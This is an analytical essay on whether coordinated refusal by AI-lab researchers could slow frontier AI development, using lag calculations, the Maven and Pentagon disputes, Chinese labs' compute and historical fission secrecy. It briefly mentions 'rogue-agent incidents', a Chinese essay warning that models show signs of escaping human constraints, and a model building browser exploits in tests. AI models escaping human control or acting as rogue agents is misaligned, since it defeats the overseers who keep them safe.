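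When Google decided in June 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the military AI programme its staff had protested against, many other companies were interested in the work. More than 100 had attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018), and The Intercept (2019) reported that other technology giants had wanted the contract Google got. Google's executives played down the contract as a $9 million deal, but The Intercept (2018) found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

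Google's Maven contract ran out in March 2019. Microsoft began Maven-related work that year and Amazon in 2020, under contracts worth about $30 million and $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. By December 2019 the data-analysis company Palantir was reportedly working on Maven too (The Next Web, 2019). Drew Cukor, an officer who later led Maven, had already helped US forces start using Palantir's software in Afghanistan in 2011, according to Lawfare's review of a history of the project.

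These dates suggest that any gap in the work was short, though some of the replacement work seems to have gone badly. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* mentions reports that the work of another contractor, Rebellion Defense, was a failure. Poulson also doubts the usual story that Palantir and Anduril, a weapons company, simply took over from Google, because public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft did afterward. Google later won a small Pentagon contract for AI that processes aerial images.

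Maven began as a way to identify objects in drone footage. It now combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, flags possible targets for human analysts and passes on their decisions. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, the Pentagon credits the system with helping to find targets for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. Google's employees changed who built Maven and may have delayed it, but did not prevent it.

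### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was also a Maven contractor until 2026, when it fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The refusal was narrow, as Anthropic already supplied Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and wanted to continue. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable for them, and he had offered to help improve the models' reliability.

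The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's technology for any lawful purpose. According to Zeale, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Stands Firm Against Demands for Its Technology by the Pentagon* reported that a $200 million contract was at stake. Officials also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei still refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI, xAI, Google and others signed the kind of contract Anthropic had turned down, Nolan reported.

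Amodei had promised that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move to another provider without disrupting military operations. A company can make that offer if it only wants to avoid taking part itself, but researchers who want to slow AI would defeat their purpose by training their replacements.

Anthropic's managers later tried to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and Curi reports that the company's researchers complicated those efforts. Staff can evidently delay their own employer's contract, but the Pentagon already had other suppliers by then.

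### Why a contract moves more easily than a research lead

In both cases the Pentagon was buying something that several companies could already provide, or soon would. The choice of suppliers has since widened. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that six labs had a model scoring above 50 on the company's index in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. A customer who loses one of the six can buy a similar model from another.

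Nobody can buy the next advance in the same way, because it doesn't exist yet. When the leading company's researchers walk out, a competitor doesn't receive their code, chips or unfinished experiments. It may gain customers and investors, but it then has to use their money to do the research, with its own staff and whatever experienced people it can find.

Contracts can also become hard to move to another company. The Pentagon eventually certified Palantir as the only possible supplier of its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, partly because a competitor would have needed dozens or even hundreds of extra connections to military data. If Palantir's engineers refused to work on Maven today, they might therefore disrupt it far more than Google did by withdrawing.

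### How to calculate a lag

One can estimate a company's lag by dividing the gap between its best model's score and the leader's by the rate at which the best score rises:

lag in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ frontier's gain in points per year

In May 2026 a forum commenter applied this reasoning to the proposal for a conditional pledge, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with a score of 160, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. The frontier was gaining 13.6 points a year, so Meta was a little over four months behind (12 × 5 ÷ 13.6). xAI's best model scored one point below Meta's. The commenter expected such labs to be two to five months behind and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part.

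Those scores have since changed. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested it again. In the September 2026 figures, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 and the original Muse Spark 152.6, a nine-point gap that makes the lag almost eight months.

The next table repeats the calculation with each company's best model in those figures. The leader is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, and Epoch AI puts the frontier's gain at 14 points a year. The last column uses each company's own recent rate of improvement instead of the frontier's.

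| Company and model | Score | Points behind | Lag at the frontier's pace | Time to reach 162.5 at its own pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| Mistral, Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 months | 33 months |
| Amazon, Nova Pro (December 2024) | 123.9 | 38.6 | Out of date | Out of date |

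The formula would put Amazon almost three years behind, but that estimate is based on a two-year-old model, so organisers of a refusal should treat Amazon's current position as unknown.

### How far to trust these figures

Dividing by an average pace can give the wrong answer when progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights had been about eight points behind the best closed models since January 2026. Dividing eight points by the average pace gives a lag of seven months, but Epoch AI measured four, because the frontier had been rising faster than its average.

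The pace may have increased further. Globaia reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the index, up from 15 before. At that rate, SpaceXAI's gap equals less than three months of Anthropic's progress, and Meta's about three months. Whether either company would catch up sooner still depends on how fast its own models improve.

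Lags also change suddenly when a company releases a model. By early April 2026, Meta's best model, Llama 4, was 19 months behind. The release of Muse Spark then cut Meta's lag to five months. An outsider assessing Meta the day before that release would have badly underestimated the company.

Something similar may have happened this autumn, after the September figures. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced two new models in October. The stronger one, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Mistral's new Large 4 scored 38 (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch AI's index to 174, but part of the rise may reflect a change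 Epoch AI made to its method that month rather than real progress.

Other tests can also rank the same model differently. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Grok 4.6 two points behind the leader and said SpaceXAI was back at the frontier, while Epoch AI's index put the same model about half a year behind. On Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, the newer Grok 4.7 scored 55% in October, compared with 69% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Planning a refusal around a difference of one or two months would be a mistake.

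### What a follower could do if the leaders stopped

A company four months behind would reach the old frontier in about four months only if it improved as fast as the frontier had. As the table shows, SpaceXAI and Meta have recently improved more slowly than that, so at those rates each would need more time to catch up than its current lag. However, each rate is based on only two models, and the rates don't include Muse Wonder.

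Until a follower reaches the old frontier, it knows that a model that good is possible and can often learn how the leader made it. To go further, it has to choose between methods nobody has tried at that scale and pay for the failed attempts itself. Followers do sometimes take the lead, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after almost two years without a record on the index. But Anthropic had some of the world's best researchers, so a weaker lab might find this much harder.

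The length of the delay would depend heavily on how fast SpaceXAI advanced. If every leading lab stopped for a year and SpaceXAI carried on at 14 points a year, the frontier would end up about five months behind where it would have been. If SpaceXAI kept to its recent pace of 8.4 points a year, it would not pass the old record until the ninth month, and the delay would be about ten months.

### Which companies a refusal would have to cover

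The frontier would stand still for, at most, roughly as long as the closest company still at work takes to catch up. The figures below estimate that time from the September scores and the frontier's average pace. Each row adds a company to those above it.

| Staff who refuse | Closest Western company still working | Its lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI as well | Google | 5 months |
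| Google as well | SpaceXAI | 5 months |
| SpaceXAI as well | Meta | 6 months |
| Meta as well | Thinking Machines | 11 months |
| Thinking Machines as well | Nvidia and Mistral | 17 months |

A refusal at Anthropic alone would hardly delay the frontier. One covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could pause it for about five months. Adding only SpaceXAI's staff would extend the pause by roughly a month, because Meta is close behind. Adding Meta's staff as well would extend it by more than five months. A one-year pause would also require the staff of Thinking Machines, a much smaller company that is not on the pledge's list. If Chinese labs continued their work, most of these pauses would be shorter.

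The list of companies that a pledge must cover would need regular revision. Google already looks like a leader rather than a follower, since Gemini 4 Argon topped Vals AI's ranking in October. Judging by Muse Wonder, even a three-month pause might now need Meta's participation. The lead changes so often that a pledge that takes a year to gather signatures could easily cover the wrong companies.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

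A single group outside an agreement can undo it, as nuclear physicists discovered in 1939. They had just learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was studying the same question, that physicists in America were considering withholding such results from publication. Szilard feared that Germany would use them.

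The Paris team published its first evidence of these neutrons in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had similar results from separate experiments at Columbia University, but delayed publication while colleagues tried to persuade the French and the British to do the same. British physicists were receptive. Joliot-Curie replied in April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. His group also stood to lose credit for the discovery if someone else published first. The Columbia physicists then published too, and on 22 April the Paris team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Within days, physicists in Germany told their government that nuclear explosives might be possible.

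Secrecy held much better from 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could hold them back. Germany's invasion of France ended the work in Paris, and two of Joliot-Curie's collaborators escaped to Britain, taking what they knew with them. Most of the Western physicists who could have published on fission were soon working for governments at war, and the Manhattan Project put many of them under military security. Still, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing, and this led him to warn Stalin.

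Szilard asked physicists to keep their results secret, which was a smaller request than asking them to refuse the work, because they could continue their research, and did. But more groups could have broken ranks, since a university laboratory with some uranium could make the crucial measurement, whereas only a few companies have the compute to train a frontier model. The physicists eventually had help from journals that could withhold papers and from governments that wanted secrecy. A pledge among AI researchers can't restrain a lab that doesn't take part, unless a government or the lab's chip suppliers agree to limit what it can train.

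## Whether Chinese labs would take up refused work

If researchers at every leading Western lab refused together, Chinese labs would still be at work. They would very probably catch up with the halted frontier, but there is much less reason to expect them to then advance it as fast as before, or to hire many of the researchers who had refused. The US Treasury secretary voiced a very common objection when he said that the Chinese wouldn't pause, but that objection combines these three separate predictions.

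### How far behind Chinese models are

The strongest downloadable Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's weights (the numbers someone needs to run a copy), and 93 days on 3 December. It grows daily until a better open model appears. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had offered paid access to the model since 23 October. The lag on that date was 52 days.

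Other tests show longer lags. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, falls between OpenAI's best models of March and April in cybersecurity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, summarises similar work by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on two earlier Chinese models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in mathematics, science, abstract reasoning, programming and cybersecurity.

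| Ability tested | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Five fields together, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI used some private tests that nobody outside CAISI could have practised on, and found a lag of eight months. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found the same pattern, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Labs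 can tune their models to public tests, and test questions can leak into training data by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it, so a poor cybersecurity score could partly reflect caution. Caution can't explain the results of its predecessor, Kimi K3, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 still completed an average of only 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5.

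Some of the difference between eight months and three may also reflect real progress, since CAISI tested V4 Pro before K3 came out in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's flagship from two months earlier in one public ranking, and that it unsettled American officials who had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-12-month lead.

All these figures compare public models. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far stronger than any they sell. If those models are three months ahead of the public ones, a Chinese lab that looks three months behind is six months behind. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, so the difference should be smaller, but the actual lag is very likely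 still longer than the lag between public models.

Which Western companies a refusal has to cover depends on how far behind Chinese labs are. On Epoch AI's September scores, SpaceXAI was about five months behind the leader and Meta six. If Chinese labs are only four months behind, the average lag for open models on that index this year, they would reach the level where the leader stopped before either company did, and signing up staff at SpaceXAI and Meta would barely lengthen the pause. If CAISI's estimate of eight months is closer, both companies would get there before the Chinese labs, so signing up their staff would still matter a great deal.

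### How followers learn from leaders

Other labs can catch up with a leader even when it keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, without explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later by Raschka's count, and published its methods.

A lab can also use distillation, which means sending a leader's model a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the replies. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3's weak results on hacking lend the accusation some support. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a lab that copied them would collect few good examples of hacking. But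 a weak score could have other causes, so the hacking results alone don't show that Moonshot distilled anything.

Chinese labs also hire researchers from leading American labs. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and that December Tencent named Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. Someone who has worked at a leading lab knows which ideas failed there, and a rival can't learn that from a product or a published paper.

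During a refusal, the halted labs would presumably keep selling their existing models, so Chinese labs could go on studying and distilling them until their own models were as good. This is the main reason to expect Chinese labs to catch up. After that, they would have no better public model to copy.

### A slower leader may slow its followers

If Chinese labs keep pace partly by copying, they would slow down once they had caught up. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On that view, the speed of Chinese labs depends partly on having other labs to follow, and they might not sustain it without them.

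Suppose that all the leading Western labs stop for 12 months, and that Chinese labs move at the normal frontier pace until they catch up. From then on they move at some fraction of that pace, p. The delay to the frontier at the end is:

delay = 12 − p × (12 − lag)

| Pace after catching up | Delay if the lag is 4 months | Delay if the lag is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal | 4 months | 8 months |
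| 75% | 6 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 10 months |
| 25% | 10 months | 11 months |

The pace matters a great deal for a long refusal with a short lag. It matters much less for a six-month refusal. With a four-month lag, for example, the delay is between four and five and a half months across the same range of paces.

However, Chinese labs increasingly invent their own methods. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the chip memory a language model needs by compressing the record it keeps of earlier words as it writes. In the same year DeepSeek published GRPO, a training method in which a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average. GRPO does without the second model that engineers had previously used to judge how well an attempt was going. Developers outside China have since used both methods.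 Moonshot adapted Muon, a training algorithm that Keller Jordan had developed on much smaller models, by adding a correction that kept it stable while training a model with a trillion parameters. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten designs released in two months of early 2026, several of them Chinese.

The Chinese labs developed these inventions themselves, and they are real contributions to the field. Most of them save memory or compute, as one would expect from labs short of chips. Chinese labs have a weaker record of being first to give language models a new kind of ability, though their record in video is better. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) rates ByteDance's Seedance as the best video generator available, so a Chinese lab can evidently lead when there is no other lab to follow.

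### Chips, and what they imply about pace

Compute is the firmest limit on what Chinese labs could do alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite pictures of the site's cooling equipment that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

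China has plenty of electricity and data centres but is short of good chips to put in them. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, treat electricity as China's great strength in the race, and Everlyn's team counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres there, against 56 in the United States. US export controls restrict the sale of the machines that make the densest chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance, for roughly 25 times less compute in total. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can supply and that Huawei has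 put off selling its AI chips abroad.

Chinese labs can train on domestic chips if they have to. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this and other claims are technically plausible. But the software for these chips is buggy and badly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for as long as they can get them.

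Smuggling is the best-known way around the export controls, but it would have to be immense to close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its 2028 domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Looser American export rules could help China far more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in a single year would give China more compute than it could make domestically until at least 2028.

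Renting chips matters more to a refusal. Chinese companies remotely use chips in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the capacity available to them this year at the equivalent of about a million H100s, and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's entire 2026 output is also roughly equivalent to a million H100s, if each of its 1.5 million chips does the work of between half and three quarters of an H100. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that there is no cap on how much a Chinese customer may rent. If a refusal left Western labs with idle chips and they rented them out, some of that capacity could end up running Chinese experiments. Other American companies would bid for it too, and Washington could forbid the rentals, but organisers would be unwise to assume that it would act in time.

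These figures allow a rough guess at p. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. With equal numbers of researchers and the Cobb-Douglas formula, its labs would do 27% as much research as American ones if labour has a weight of one third, and 37% with equal weights. A 12-month refusal with a four-month lag would then delay the frontier by nine to ten months. The guess is rough partly because it counts all the AI chips in each country, whatever they are used for, and leaves out rented ones. Chinese labs have also stayed within months of the frontier despite having less compute. Either they learn a great deal from the leaders, in which case the guess at p is reasonable, or they use compute much better than the formula implies, in which case it is too low.

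Money also limits how much refused work Chinese labs could take up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability, because investment follows revenue. Moonshot charges half what Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and other companies can run a model whose weights are public. Customers would have little reason to leave a halted Western lab while its models were still the best. Once Chinese models overtook them, sales would probably shift to Chinese labs, which could then afford more compute just as Western labs wanted to restart.

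### Whether Chinese labs would hire those who refused

A researcher who stops work because they think AI is dangerous has no obvious reason to build it at a Chinese lab instead. The researchers who moved to ByteDance and Tencent did so for ordinary career reasons. A refusal would make such moves more common only if many participants cared more about their employer's conduct than about the pace of AI.

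Visa problems are the more likely way for refusers to end up at Chinese labs. A Chinese citizen whom an American lab fired for refusing might fail to find a new visa sponsor in time and have to return to China, where the only employers who want their skills are doing capability work. Before the refusal began, organisers could reduce this risk by finding universities or safety organisations willing to sponsor these researchers.

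Chinese labs also depend less on researchers returning from abroad than they once did. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 28% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2022, up from 11% in 2019. Chinese labs could therefore take up refused work without hiring anyone who refused it, so blocking such hires would do little to slow them.

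The Chinese authorities seem to worry about people in AI leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand over their passports. Such restrictions keep knowledge in China and make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to meet and build trust.

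### Whether China might slow down too

A refusal inside Chinese labs looks unlikely, partly because China has no independent trade unions. Programmers there campaigned together online against 12-hour days in 2019, but they were not challenging a national priority. The number of labs also makes a refusal harder to coordinate. The conditional pledge proposed in May lists Alibaba and DeepSeek but omits Moonshot and Z.ai, which made the strongest Chinese models this autumn. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier.

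The Chinese state is a more plausible participant, since it could order every lab to stop at once. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

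Chinese scientists have gone further than officials. In Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The American lab employees asked for something similar in their July 2026 petition, which concentrated on automated AI development. Moonshot's decision to weaken its model's hacking ability is a small sign that a Chinese lab will sometimes give up performance for safety.

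None of this is a promise to slow down, since a safety standard can leave the pace of research unchanged and an essay does not bind the government. China is also behind, so it would lose less from a general slowdown than the United States would, and one would expect Beijing to call for restraint whether or not it was sincere. A pessimist can therefore read the essay as an attempt to encourage a Western pause that Chinese labs would use to catch up. A rule that made Chinese labs delay something they wanted to release would be better evidence of sincerity, as would an offer to let foreigners inspect their data centres.

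### Would a Western pause hand China the lead?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against a pause in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a real way to enforce an agreement. He preferred to slow China down by denying it chips, which might give democracies some room to move more carefully. Anthropic has since argued for a pause mechanism that covers several countries, so its position is now mainly that nobody should stop before there is an agreement, rather than that agreement is impossible.

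Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, rejects the reasoning behind this. According to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, he said that people at Anthropic understand the dangers well but are caught up in a race to be first, because they believe nobody else will behave responsibly. He called it an arrogant gamble to accept the race and trust oneself to control how it ends. Applied to China, his objection is that the company's leaders take it as settled that Beijing won't agree to slow down, and then act in ways that make agreement less likely. Amodei could answer that wrongly trusting Beijing would be very hard to undo. Neither can prove the point, because no American government has yet offered China a mutual slowdown.

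If Western labs stopped for six months and Chinese labs were four months behind, the Chinese labs would end up two months ahead at the normal pace, or one month ahead if they slowed to half that pace after catching up. If they started eight months behind, they would still be two months short of the old frontier when Western researchers came back. The Western labs would then restart with several times as much compute as the Chinese labs, and they could study any models and methods those labs had published in the meantime. A lead of a month or two probably wouldn't last long, unless AI research had become so automated by then that it was enough to pull away for good. Pause supporters who expect that kind of automation soon have the most reason to worry about China, and they are often the people who most want to stop.

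Refusal could also make the most capable AI more widely available, a risk often left out of the argument about leads. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. In a test by Epoch AI that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If labs that publish their models took the lead, anyone with enough chips could run the most capable AI in the world, including people whom a Western lab would have refused to serve. Chinese labs might stop publishing once they were ahead, which would reduce that danger but also make it harder for Western labs to catch up with them.

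## Whether refusal would slow the most cautious labs first

A refusal could also change which Western lab is in front. Researchers who fear AI are the most likely to refuse capability work, and many of them work at the same few companies. Those companies would lose the most labour and slow down relative to competitors whose staff are less worried. If the people who leave care more about safety than those who stay, then even if nobody changes their mind, the remaining workforce will care less about safety on average than the original one did.

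Refusal could cause a careful lab to lose its lead, and it could also leave labs with fewer people who argue for caution. A remedy for one of these harms may not reduce the other.

### The dispute over Leo Gao's pledge

In August 2026 Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who had signed the July petition, proposed a pledge online for safety staff at the labs. Signatories would do no capability work and would ask whether each project, even one described as safety work, did more good than harm. They would also keep in touch with people outside the labs whose views on safety they respected. Gao wrote that he had roughly followed these rules during his five years at OpenAI.

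One commenter replied that safety staff at big labs help capability work along whatever they promise, so they should quit. Another thought this would be a bad mistake, because the lab would replace each worried employee with someone slightly less able and much less aware of the risks, changing its culture but hardly slowing its work. If many people had quit years ago, this commenter argued, the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 would have happened about a year later, at labs that had filtered out nearly everyone who cared. Those labs would have disclosed less and would not be pushing for regulation or a possible pause. In this commenter's view, if only some of the worried researchers leave, AI slows by 1% and the field's awareness of the danger falls by 10%.

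The commenter who favoured quitting answered that people who leave can put the same effort into speaking and organising against the lab from outside. Whether that works better than staying depends on how open the lab still is to reform. The commenter cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024 and went on to work on the AI 2027 scenario, and thought he did more good by quitting than he could have done by staying. The commenter also wanted talented people to feel ashamed of joining a lab, and compared this with how campaigners turned opinion against nuclear power.

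Both percentages are illustrative and nobody has measured either, but they are consistent with each other. If one employee in five is worried and one in ten of the worried leaves, the lab loses 2% of its staff, 10% of its worried people and, if output varies with the square root of labour, about 1% of its pace. Nobody knows whether a lab with 18 worried people out of 98 would behave differently from one with 20 out of 100.

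Kokotajlo is only one example, and researchers who resign from a lab can't count on a public audience, since how many people listen depends partly on timing. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), public opinion had turned against data centres by then, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had no such backlash to build on when he quit Google in 2023.

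### What happens to a careful lab's lead

Suppose lab A is careful, lab B is less so, and A is three months ahead. Suppose also that output at both labs varies with the square root of labour, as in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. If 40% of A's researchers refuse, A runs at √0.6, or 77% of its normal pace. If 10% of B's refuse, B runs at √0.9, or 95%. B gains about 0.17 months on A every month, so a six-month refusal shrinks A's lead by about one month. The refusal would have to last about 17 months to eliminate the lead.

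The frontier also slows, because A has the best models until B passes it. After six months, the best model is about six weeks behind where it would have been. If the two labs are the same size, an even split of the same number of refusers, 25% at each lab, would have delayed the frontier by only about three and a half weeks, and A would have kept its whole lead. An uneven refusal can therefore delay the frontier more than an even one, but it sets the careful lab back relative to its rival.

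The result depends heavily on where A starts. The table applies the same six-month refusal to three starting positions.

| A's position at the start | Delay to the frontier | A's position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months ahead | 6 weeks | 2 months ahead |
| Three weeks ahead | 1 month | 11 days behind |
| Three weeks behind | 9 days | 7 to 8 weeks behind |

Anthropic led OpenAI by about three weeks on Epoch AI's September scores. If the careful lab is already behind, its researchers' refusal does almost nothing to slow the frontier and puts that lab much further back, which is what critics of refusal fear.

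Refusal could damage culture most at B, the less cautious lab. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people at A are worried, but only 15 of every 100 at B. If only worried people refuse, and 40 leave A and 10 leave B for good, the worried share falls from 80% to 67% at A and from 15% to 6% at B. A would slow more, but B would lose most of the few people who would have objected to a reckless decision or reported it. The damage would be much smaller if the people who refused went on leave and came back after six months.

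### Who would refuse

The July petition is the best public evidence of where worried staff work. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's number of signatures by its employee count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
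| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

OpenAI's total looks too high, since the company was planning to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year, which would make its share 4.4%. DeepMind's true share may be below 1.9%, because a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) groups all Google signatories together, including at least one from Google Cloud. In the same copy, 62 of the 1,134 signatures are from Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. Even with these corrections, worried staff seem to be concentrated at Anthropic.

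Signing was easy there, though. Anthropic endorsed the petition, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it. OpenAI also endorsed it, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed it. Signing a statement that managers support does not show that employees would defy them. The Anthropic signatories also include a recruiter and a salesman, whose absence would not slow any research. One signatory, Coxon, did go further and resigned about six weeks later.

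Suppose only the signatories refused, for six months, and that they were as common among researchers as among other staff. By the square-root formula, Anthropic would lose about nine days of research and OpenAI three. The six-day difference is trivial. But organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so signatories may be much more common in research. If they were three times as common in research as first assumed, Anthropic would lose 29 days and OpenAI nine, and the 20-day difference would use up nearly all of Anthropic's three-week lead.

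A survey of lab staff would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one that compares the labs or asks who would refuse. The conditional pledge's author proposed such a survey in May. The AI Impacts surveys cover machine-learning researchers in general, so they can't show how worry varies between employers.

The remaining evidence is insiders' impressions. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports the view of Coxon, who had worked at both companies, that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks well. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, the people most inclined to refuse are also among the hardest to replace, so counting how many refuse would understate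 a careful lab's loss.

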